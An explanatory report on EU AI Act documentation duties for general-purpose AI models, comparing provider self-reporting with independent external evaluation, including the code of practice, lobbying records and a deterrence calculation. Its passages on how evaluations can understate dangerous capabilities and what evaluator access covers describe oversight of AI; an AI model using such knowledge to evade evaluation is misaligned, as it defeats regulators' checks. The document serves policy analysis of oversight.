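# Transparency evidence for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act: provider self-report and independent verification

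## What providers must document, and who gets to see it

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that screens job applicants. One chapter, Articles 51 to 56, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The chapter's duties fall on the provider, the company or body that places such a model on the EU market. A company that builds an AI system on another company's model is a downstream provider, and it depends on the model's provider for most of what it knows about the model.

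The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers, did not train the models, so it also starts from the provider's documentation to learn how much electricity a training run consumed or where the training text came from. Judging whether outsiders could supply the same facts requires knowing what providers must document, how precisely, and for whom.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. A provider that builds its model into its own product also does this. Using a model for purely internal processes is exempt only if the process is not essential to a product or service for third parties, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model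 does not carry systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that fine-tune someone else's model become providers themselves only in exceptional cases.

### The duties in the Act

Article 53(1) contains four duties. In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 53*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, every provider must:

- (a) draw up technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities when they request it;
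- (b) draw up separate information for downstream providers and make it available to them, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own duties under the Act;
- (c) adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

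Annex XI sets the minimum contents of (a), the documentation for authorities, and Annex XII sets those of (b), the package for downstream providers. Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to the most capable models. *Annex XII*, as hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution methods, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats and licence. It also lists the technical means for integrating the model and the type, provenance and curation of the data. Only Annex XI lists training compute and energy consumption, so a downstream provider that wants to work out its product's carbon footprint has no right to those figures under Annex XII.

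Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from duties (a) and (b). To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publish its parameters, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and information on its architecture and usage. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. Anyone can download and inspect the weights of such a model, but they don't show how much compute or electricity was used to train it, and the provider no longer has to document either for the authorities.

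The exception stops at models with systemic risk, the most capable class. The Act defines this class by "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 55(1), in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, adds four duties for their providers:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave);
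- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

All four fall on the provider, the evaluation included. Article 55(1) does not mention an outside tester.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. The Omnibus is best known for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the documentation duties for models, and Articles 53 and 55 and Annexes XI and XII keep their original wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists only one amendment within Articles 51 to 56, a new Article 56(6). Under it, the Commission assesses whether codes of practice cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the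 opinion of the AI Board (the body that brings the member states together), and publishes the result.

The timetable is also unchanged. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to demand information and access to models, began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the European Commission (2025) gives 2 August 2027 as the date the duties begin. So in October 2026 the AI Office can demand the documentation for a model released in September 2025, but the provider of a model released in early 2025 may still lawfully have none.

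### The code of practice and who has signed it

Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and complying with one brings a legal presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither route must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55(2) offers the same options for models with systemic risk.

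The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code with many stakeholders, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate voluntary tool. Its transparency and copyright chapters are open to every provider, while its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only models with systemic risk. The Commission says that signing the code means less paperwork and more legal certainty than showing compliance in other ways.

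However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter*, whose working group Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani chaired, has signatories recognise that adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The safety chapter contains the same sentence. The AI Office could therefore find that a company followed every measure in the code and still conclude that its documentation falls short of Article 53.

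As of August 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies and organisations as full signatories of the code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Non-signatories must provide the same documentation under the Act, but they have not committed to following the code, which supplies nearly all the detail about precision, format and deadlines.

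### The Model Documentation Form

Measure 1.1 of the transparency chapter commits a signatory to documenting all the information listed in the standard Model Documentation Form by the time it places a model on the market. The company may use the form itself or record the same information in another way. It must update the record when relevant facts change and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's market release. Crosses beside each item on the form show which of the AI Office, the national competent authorities (the bodies that enforce the Act in each member state) and downstream providers receive it.

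Under general information, the provider first enters its legal name, the model's name and versions, the release dates, and any earlier model from which this one derives. All three recipients get these details. Only the authorities also receive evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file and that changes if the file does. Under distribution and licences, the provider lists the channels through which people can get the model and the level of access on each, from full weights down to black-box access, where a user can only send inputs and see outputs.

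Under model properties, providers describe the architecture (20 words are recommended), design choices, input and output types, and size. Under use, they document the acceptable use policy, the intended or prohibited uses, and the kinds of AI system the model can be integrated into. This second group also has three items on the technical means, hardware and software for integration, which only downstream providers receive.

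The provider describes the main stages and methods of training, what it optimised the model for, and how and why it made the key design choices. Only the authorities see these answers. For data, all recipients see the type, the broad categories of source (web crawling, private third-party datasets, user data, public datasets, synthetic data and so on), and the methods of cleaning and processing. The authorities also see how the provider obtained and selected the data, what subjects, languages and regions it covers, and what the provider did to detect unlawful material and address bias. The recommended lengths for the five narrative answers on data add up to about 1,400 words, which is very little for a corpus that may run to trillions of words, although the AI Office may ask for more.

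The numerical items show most clearly how the form rations detail. Oliver and Bommasani grade the precision by recipient:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | at least two significant figures | one of eight ranges | one of eight ranges |
| Training compute, in floating-point operations | at least two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
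| Training time | calendar days and hardware days, at least one significant figure | one of four ranges | nothing |
| Size of the training, testing and validation data | at least two significant figures | at least one significant figure | nothing |
| Training energy, in megawatt-hours | at least two significant figures | at least two significant figures | nothing |
| Compute for a benchmark inference task | at least two significant figures | at least two significant figures | nothing |

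Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The ranges run from "1 to 500 million" to "more than 1 trillion", so a downstream provider cannot tell a model of 1.1 trillion parameters from one of 10 trillion. Accepting a range is a generous reading of Annex XII, which uses the phrase "number of parameters", and a strict reader could object. But a range protects a figure that many developers treat as a trade secret, and it is hard to see which duty of a downstream provider would require the exact count.

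The form requires two significant figures, but a precise figure can still be inaccurate. Compute and energy figures may be "measured or estimated", and the provider describes the method it used. A compute figure of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations satisfies the form on its face even if a poor method has made it wrong by half. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to adopt binding rules on how to measure these quantities, with the stated aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation". Until it does, each provider picks its own method, and two providers' energy figures may differ because they counted different activities as part of the training run.

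The energy field is the weakest of the numerical items. A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used. If a cloud or hardware company has withheld critical information, the provider may enter "N/A" and name the kind of information it lacks. The documentation omits energy used during inference, the everyday use of the model. Oliver and Bommasani reason that this energy depends on more than the model itself, so the provider instead reports the compute for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments) on stated hardware, and chooses both the task and the hardware.

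Article 53(1)(a) requires a model's technical documentation to include "the results of its evaluation", but the form has no field for test scores. The safety chapter fills this gap for models with systemic risk. For other models, a signatory can complete the form without recording any evaluation results.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories should give downstream providers their share of the information without waiting for a request. If a downstream provider needs more to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances and subject to trade secrets. The AI Office and national authorities receive information only when the AI Office requests it. The request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and it may cover only what is strictly necessary for the task. National authorities must go through the AI Office, typically to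 check a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. A signatory's documentation may therefore go unread by any regulator for the whole life of the model. All recipients must keep the information confidential under Article 78.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories must control the documented information for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance, and protect it from unintended alteration. Oliver and Bommasani encourage them to follow established protocols and technical standards. Signatories do these checks themselves. No measure in the transparency chapter provides for anyone outside the company to compare the compute figure with the data-centre logs, or the list of data sources with the data.

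### What the safety chapter adds

Providers of models with systemic risk must document much more, and they must send much of it without being asked. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commits signatories to two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risk across its models, and the Safety and Security Model Report covers a single model or sometimes several related ones. Signatories must give the AI Office access to both without redactions, except any that national security law requires in the Model Report.

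The Model Report first describes the model and its intended behaviour, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). The provider then justifies its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable, details the safety margins, and names the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The provider also explains who decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced that decision.

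Signatories report all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk and describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's full abilities so that a test does not understate them. They must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply a sufficiently large number if the AI Office asks. Samwald and colleagues explain that the samples should make independent interpretation of the results possible. This is one of the few places in the code where the regulator gets raw material as well as the provider's account of it, though the sample is small and the provider draws it.

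Under Measure 7.4, the signatory attaches to its report any available reports from independent external evaluators and independent security reviewers, but does not have to endorse them. If no independent external evaluator took part, the signatory must justify the omission under Appendix 3.5, which sets out when such testing is necessary. The signatory's report also describes the access and resources that internal and external testers received, or the signatory can arrange for the external testers to write that description and send it directly to the AI Office.

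The report is due the day the provider places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version with the risk justification without delay. People may therefore start using the model before the AI Office has read the report. Signatories must update the report when something materially undermines the justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Small and mid-sized companies may give less detail.

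Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These reports include a root cause analysis, which the provider writes before the final version.

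Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep the documentation described in Section 2 of Annex XI for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. It consists of detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the model fits into AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations.

### What the public sees

The public gets the least information, and its only firm entitlement is the training-content summary under Article 53(1)(d), which open-source providers must also publish. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025) dates the AI Office's template for this summary to 24 July 2025. Under Measure 1.2, signatories also publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request documents. They are encouraged to consider disclosing some or all of their documentation, but do not have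 to.

For models with systemic risk, Measure 10.2 calls for providers to publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The provider makes the initial judgement about whether this is necessary. It may remove anything that would weaken its safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summaries must still include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and mitigations. Providers need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. An outside researcher checking a provider's claims therefore has only an edited summary to work from, and sometimes no summary at all.

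### What it would mean to substitute outside evidence

Outsiders also produce evidence about models. Researchers estimate training compute, testing organisations measure capabilities, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can examine the file. Asking whether such evidence could replace the provider's documentation combines three separate questions, which can have different answers for the same fact.

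A lawyer will want to know whether outside evidence can fulfil the provider's legal duty. Article 53(1) requires the provider to draw up the documentation and keep it current, and an estimate published by someone else does not meet that requirement. A scientist will want to know whether the evidence establishes the fact, and how precisely. A regulator will want to know whether the evidence is good enough to rely on for the decision at hand.

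Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can verify its exact parameter count, which is more precise than the two significant figures on the form. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must still document it for the AI Office, because the open-source exception does not cover such models. If an outside estimate of a closed model's training energy were good only to within a factor of three, it could not fill the field on the form or prove the true figure. But if the provider had reported a tenth of that estimate, the AI Office would have a sound reason to ask how it arrived at its number.

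Who produced a piece of evidence is a separate question from whether anyone else can check it. A self-report is a provider's statement about its own model that nobody else has checked, and nearly everything on the Model Documentation Form is self-reported. An outside measurement is a figure or finding that someone other than the provider obtained, with or without the provider's help. It removes the provider's interest in the result, but readers may still have to trust whoever did the measuring. For example, they can't check a testing firm's published score if the firm keeps its questions private.

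Evidence is verifiable if another party can check it without trusting whoever produced it, including the provider. For example, the provider computes the secure hash on the form, and anyone who holds the file can compute it again and compare. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the provider documented, but not how the provider trained it. The five random samples in the Model Report nearly meet this standard. The AI Office can read and rescore them, but it cannot tell from the samples alone whether the provider picked them at random or whether they came from the version of the model that went on sale.

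## The case for relying on the provider's own documents

Large AI developers and their trade associations have argued that regulators should rely mainly on what the provider writes about its own model, and that the provider should decide when to bring in outsiders. They have a commercial interest in this position, but several of their arguments hold up regardless of who makes them, and the AI Act puts the whole documentation duty on the provider.

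### What the provider knows and answers for

The Model Documentation Form asks providers how they obtained their data and why they made their key design choices. Nobody can learn the answers by examining the finished model. Even published weights won't show whether the developer kept the model small to save money or because a larger version failed to train. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most capable models, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that "internal teams possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes."

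Outsiders may also lack the means to repeat a test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for the launch of its open-weight gpt-oss models, the company tested whether a malicious user could retrain them until they became dangerously capable in areas such as biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI did the retraining itself because the work needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. It then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, who probably could not have run the test themselves but recommended changes to it. OpenAI adopted some of the changes and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

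A second argument is that the provider can be penalised for giving false information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and gives that company's board oversight of systemic risk. If OpenAI Ireland gave the AI Office a false compute figure, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A research group that published a wrong estimate of the same figure would not face such a fine.

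Provider documentation also has the advantage of a common format. Outside researchers choose their own models and methods, so their findings are rarely comparable across companies.

Providers should write the documentation because they know the most about their models, but other people can still check it. An outsider can read a data licence, a crawler's log or an electricity bill. Only the reasons behind a decision are private, and even those are usually recorded in emails and meeting notes. Providers don't know everything either. For example, they can answer "N/A" for energy use when they don't know it.

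The argument from comparability is weaker, because providers who fill in the same form still choose their own methods of measurement. While the code was being drafted, Microsoft asked in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) for items such as inference compute to be removed, partly because readers could misinterpret the figures without standard ways to track them.

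### Trade secrets, model weights and scarce evaluators

When Google agreed to sign the code in July 2025, Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets could chill European model development" (Euronews, 2025). SIIA, a US software trade body, had told the AI Office that overly rigid transparency rules might expose trade secrets or security vulnerabilities. It preferred model cards, the short descriptions that developers already publish.

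The security risk goes beyond leaking trade secrets to a competitor, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI protects its unreleased weights with encryption, logging and a requirement that several people approve access, and each outside team with deep access adds another route it must defend. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Testing also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that some outside tests had gone beyond their intended boundaries, and it is reviewing how it grants testers such access.

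These are good reasons not to publish everything and not to hand weights to every evaluator who asks. They are much weaker reasons to withhold information from the AI Office, which is bound to confidentiality. Many checks, such as comparing a training-energy figure with the data centre's meter readings, don't require access to the weights. OpenAI has also found a workable way to share secrets with outside assessors it chooses, by having them sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications for its approval.

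Qualified assessors are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum finds that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that few experts combine deep domain knowledge with the skill to draw out a model's full abilities. It adds that the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) still described standards in this area as emerging.

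The shortage is real, but unsettled methods are as much a problem for a company's own tests as for anyone else's. A biology test that measures textbook knowledge when it should measure the ability to make a weapon is a bad test, whoever runs it. The Forum's report contains some of the best evidence for repeating a developer's tests. It describes how assessors who do so often find errors in the original set-up, results that change greatly with small changes in wording, and biased scoring.

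### What industry asked for while the code was in draft

Germany's public lobby register contains a five-page paper from spring 2025 with no named author, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Microsoft's register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that the company's German subsidiary sent the paper to the federal economics ministry on 8 April 2025.

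Microsoft wanted the code to encourage external assessment and not require it. The Act tells providers to evaluate their models without prescribing who runs the tests, it argued, and Recital 114 (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) allows internal or external testing. It also argued that there were few expert assessors and no established criteria for judging whether an outside test is valid. Compulsory external assessment would therefore use up limited resources "without clear value towards regulatory outcomes". Microsoft proposed that the code encourage external assessment before release when three conditions hold together:

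- the model poses additional risks compared with existing models of its class;
- the provider lacks sufficient internal expertise to assess the relevant risks;
- the provider can find qualified external assessors.

The second condition would remove most of the proposal's effect. The provider would presumably judge its own expertise, and a company that can build one of the world's most capable models will seldom conclude that it can't test it. External assessment would then hardly ever be encouraged for the developers of the most capable models. Outside assessors also offer independence, which the condition leaves out. Even an excellent in-house team may work for an employer that wants to release the model quickly.

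Microsoft also wanted the code to put less emphasis on giving evaluators access to a model's internals, and suggested alternatives such as outside contributions to internal tests and bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. In its paper on the second draft, it had already objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, with engineering support and computing budgets from the provider. It also opposed two copyright measures in that paper, on the ground that they would reverse the burden of proof by making companies demonstrate their compliance proactively. This last objection conflicts somewhat with the wider case for self-documentation, because if the authorities are to rely on a provider's documents, the provider can reasonably be expected to put its proof in them.

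Microsoft asked for the documentation form to accept ranges instead of exact counts of training data and to drop inference compute. It got little of this, since the final version kept both items in some form. Microsoft signed the code even though the final safety chapter also goes further than the company wanted, by requiring providers to justify going without an independent external evaluator.

Several industry groups took similar positions. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. After the final text was published, the Business Software Alliance welcomed its better protection of trade secrets (Agence Europe, *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025), but the German digital association Bitkom (2025) still found the assessment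 duties too broad and too vague. The Future of Life Institute took the opposite side in a rare such entry in the German register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), asking for the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

### How signatories describe their compliance

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law. Under the framework, the company assesses the risk, decides whether it is acceptable and writes the Model Report. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", possibly including independent evaluators, but the wording does not commit it to doing so. The company also assesses the framework at least once a year, and if it finds that it has not adhered to the code, it writes its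 own corrective plan.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), dated two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, cites the company's published safety reports, its network of outside testers and its work with the US and British government testing institutes. It does not mention the compulsory copyright policy or training-content summary.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Elsewhere, it cites its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as "independent validation" of its risk frameworks. The certification has some value, but it concerns the company's procedures. A certifier can confirm that Anthropic has a process for recording training compute without confirming the compute figure for any model.

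xAI is the reluctant signatory. It said that the parts of the Act and the code not concerned with safety contain requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### The comparison with company accounts

Company accounts are a precedent that supports the Act's choice to have providers write the evidence about their own models, despite their interest in what it shows. A company's management prepares the accounts because only management has the ledgers and knows what each payment was for. A bank analyst's estimate of revenue, however good, is no substitute for them.

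In the EU, medium-sized and large companies must also have their annual accounts audited. Management prepares the accounts, and the auditor tests them by comparing a sample of entries with invoices and bank records, then gives a signed opinion on whether they present a fair picture. Lenders and investors rely on management's figures largely because someone else has examined them. The code's transparency chapter similarly has providers document their own models, but it includes no equivalent of the audit.

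The nearest equivalent in AI is what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, in which outsiders examine the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, check whether those tests measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. The Forum acknowledges that a reviewer who only reads the documentation learns how the developer meant things to work, which may differ from how they actually work. Financial auditors address this problem by checking bank records. The Forum also excludes regulatory compliance assessments from its report, so its members have not proposed an audit of the documents that the AI Office receives.

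Financial auditors can use accounting standards to determine when a sale counts as revenue, but there is not yet a binding rule for which computations count as part of a training run. An auditor of AI documentation could therefore confirm that a provider had followed its stated method, but not whether the method was right.

Secrecy is a poor reason to reject independent audits. OpenAI undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time, and it holds ISO 27001 certification for information security. Outsiders therefore already inspect the systems that guard its most valuable secrets. Letting a similar firm check a reported compute figure against the training logs would be a smaller step.

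### What fines can deter

The argument from responsibility assumes that the threat of a fine keeps providers honest, but the threat works only if a provider expects the Commission to discover dishonesty.

A hypothetical provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion has trained a model on a dataset it had no right to use. Admitting this would cost it €20 million in licence fees, so it leaves the dataset out of its documentation. The largest possible fine, at 3% of turnover, is €300 million. The expected fine is that amount multiplied by the chance that the Commission discovers the omission and imposes the fine.

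| Chance of discovery and fine (invented) | Expected fine | Net result of the omission for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €150 million | loses €130 million |
| 20% | €60 million | loses €40 million |
| 10% | €30 million | loses €10 million |
| 5% | €15 million | gains €5 million |
| 1% | €3 million | gains €17 million |

The omission becomes profitable when the chance falls below 20/300, or about 6.7%. If the Commission typically imposed a quarter of the maximum fine, the threshold would rise to about 27%.

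The probability of a fine is the product of the probabilities of each step leading to it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI Office requests the document, a 20% chance that it then notices the gap, and an 80% chance that it can prove the breach and impose the maximum. The overall chance is 4.8% and the expected fine is €14.4 million, which is less than the €20 million at stake. If an outside check raised the chance of noticing the gap from 20% to 60%, the expected fine would triple to €43.2 million and the omission would no longer be profitable. Tripling the maximum fine would have the same effect but would require a change in the law.

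Real companies are less calculating than this. A false entry usually requires several employees to keep quiet, and exposure would also lose the company customers and lead to lawsuits. These pressures strengthen the deterrent, though most of them also depend on someone discovering the false entry. Fines do little about honest mistakes, because a provider that believes a wrong energy figure doesn't know it needs correcting. The risk of a penalty for negligence may still persuade it to check its calculations.

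Until recently, the Commission had little chance of finding out. In May 2026 it depended on companies volunteering access to their most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access, which should improve its chances if it uses that power.

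Even when the AI Office knows about an incident, it may struggle to justify a fine, because the Act's reporting rule is vague. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents, and Euractiv notes that it is not entirely clear how severe an incident must be to count. Under such a rule, a provider can leave an incident unreported without having lied.

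## The case for independent external evaluators

Fines deter false or mistaken entries only when someone is likely to notice them, and a provider's own staff have little reason to look for them. Several organisations therefore asked for outsiders to test the most capable models before release. Their argument concerns the safety evidence in the Model Report. It applies much less to the compute, energy and data entries on the Model Documentation Form, because checking those depends more on meter readings or server logs than on skilled testers.

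### Why a provider should not mark its own tests

The European technology policy think tank interface argued for compulsory outside assessment in March 2025, while the code was still in draft. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) point out that anyone who tests a general-purpose model has great discretion over the method. A company that wants to launch the model can choose a method that gives the result it needs.

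A provider can understate a model's dangerous capabilities without lying. Suppose a model writes working malware in 2% of its attempts. A tester who runs the task once has a 2% chance of seeing a success, while one who runs it 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Both can truthfully report what they saw. If the provider has already announced a launch date, its own team has some reason to stop testing early. An outside team has less reason to do so, provided its income doesn't depend on the provider.

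Soder and Oueslati cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that profit motives undermine internal checks. Boeing supports the point well, because the US aviation regulator had left much of the 737 MAX's safety certification to Boeing's own employees. Enron and Wirecard are poor examples, because outside auditors (Arthur Andersen and EY) approved their accounts for years. Those two scandals suggest that outside scrutiny helps only if the outsider is truly independent and actually checks.

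Outside evaluators can also know things that a company's staff don't. Testing one model may take specialists in cybersecurity, disinformation and social science, and few companies employ all of them. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI developers together with researchers and civil society groups, gives this wider expertise as a main reason for independent assessment, along with public trust that the results are objective. A finding by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, that assessors often uncover errors when they repeat a developer's tests also supports independent assessment.

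EU law tends to require third-party assessment as a product's danger or the uncertainty about it grows, which favours outside assessment of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Soder and Oueslati make a popular comparison with other dangerous products, asking how general-purpose models can escape third-party assessment if syringes and boilers cannot. Their claim that the EU requires such assessment in all safety-critical industries is too strong, because the AI Act itself lets providers of most high-risk AI systems assess their own conformity, and makers of the simplest medical devices do the same.

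A better comparison for supporters of independent evaluation is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, even though their technology is commercially sensitive and the market for such audits was new. AI developers raise both points as objections to external evaluation.

Soder and Oueslati also make an economic argument. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small European company that builds on a large developer's model must accept the developer's terms or do without the model. Compulsory assessment would give that company credible information it could not get by negotiating. The final code delivers little of this benefit, because evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report, and downstream providers have no right to see them.

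### How the requirement changed from draft to draft

The three drafts of the code of practice came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* (2025). Under the first draft, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators, who might also review the provider's own evidence. In *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, The Decoder noted that this went beyond Recital 114, which leaves room for purely internal testing, and asked whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models. The Act allowed the Commission to make an approved code binding across the EU, which on The Decoder's reading would have given the tests the force of law.

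The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept outside assessment but added an exemption for models similar to ones already assessed. It still named the AI Office as a possible evaluator. Its measures for protecting model weights included frequent security reviews "by an accredited third party".

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 336 responses to the second draft and explains how the drafters addressed objections to external evaluation. Because stakeholders doubted that enough competent evaluators existed, the drafters postponed the duty to use them to 2 November 2025. Some stakeholders worried about trade secrets, and the drafters confirmed that a provider could turn away an evaluator who refused to protect confidential information, even if that left it with no evaluator. Others disliked the prospect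 of testing by the AI Office, and the drafters answered that signatories could choose any assessor who met the criteria.

This did not settle the matter. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome", and Microsoft asked for them to become voluntary. Soder and Oueslati wanted a stricter rule, under which a provider could go without an assessor only if a four-week search had found nobody qualified. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), recalls discussions about removing the requirement altogether. It survived into the final text of July 2025, with changes in both directions:

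| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Task for outsiders before release | systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations | model evaluations |
| Exempt models | "safely derived" models, and models similarly safe to or safer than another | models similarly safe to or safer than another |
| Example of an adequate search | public call of at least two weeks | public call of 20 business days |
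| Who counts as qualified | assessors recognised by the AI Office, or assessors who meet set criteria | evaluators who meet set criteria |
| Normal limit on holding back a researcher's findings | 30 days | 30 business days |

The twenty business days match the four weeks that interface had asked for. But the final text keeps the exemption for similar models, which interface had proposed ending. Under the final text, outsiders also only run tests, which don't show who might misuse a model or how much harm would follow. The third draft would have had them assess the risk itself, including both of these questions.

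ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI and took part in the drafting, criticises how the code was drafted. According to its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the last stages combined a few rounds of open consultation with several closed-door workshops for providers, and the resulting code relies heavily on what the companies already did. The evidence of company influence is mixed on external evaluation, since the companies that wanted a voluntary system did not get one.

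### What signatories owe before release

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter contains the core rule on independent external evaluators. According to Samwald and colleagues, it applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory carries out before release and repeats whenever something undermines its case that the model is safe enough. The lighter automated tests that the signatory runs during development do not require external evaluators.

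The rule applies separately to each systemic risk, and every signatory must consider at least four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Independent external evaluators test the model "in addition to" the provider's own evaluation teams, so an external test never excuses the provider from testing. Whether an evaluator's statement could legally replace the provider's is a separate question.

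An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its associated companies, and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should secure that freedom. To be qualified, it also needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, adequate information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets if it will see any.

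The signatory has to give evaluators what they need to do the job. Depending on the test, this can include:

- the model's internal activations and raw outputs, and its chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers);
- the version with the fewest safety mitigations, so that a refusal does not hide an ability;
- the system prompt, relevant training data, the test sets and earlier results;
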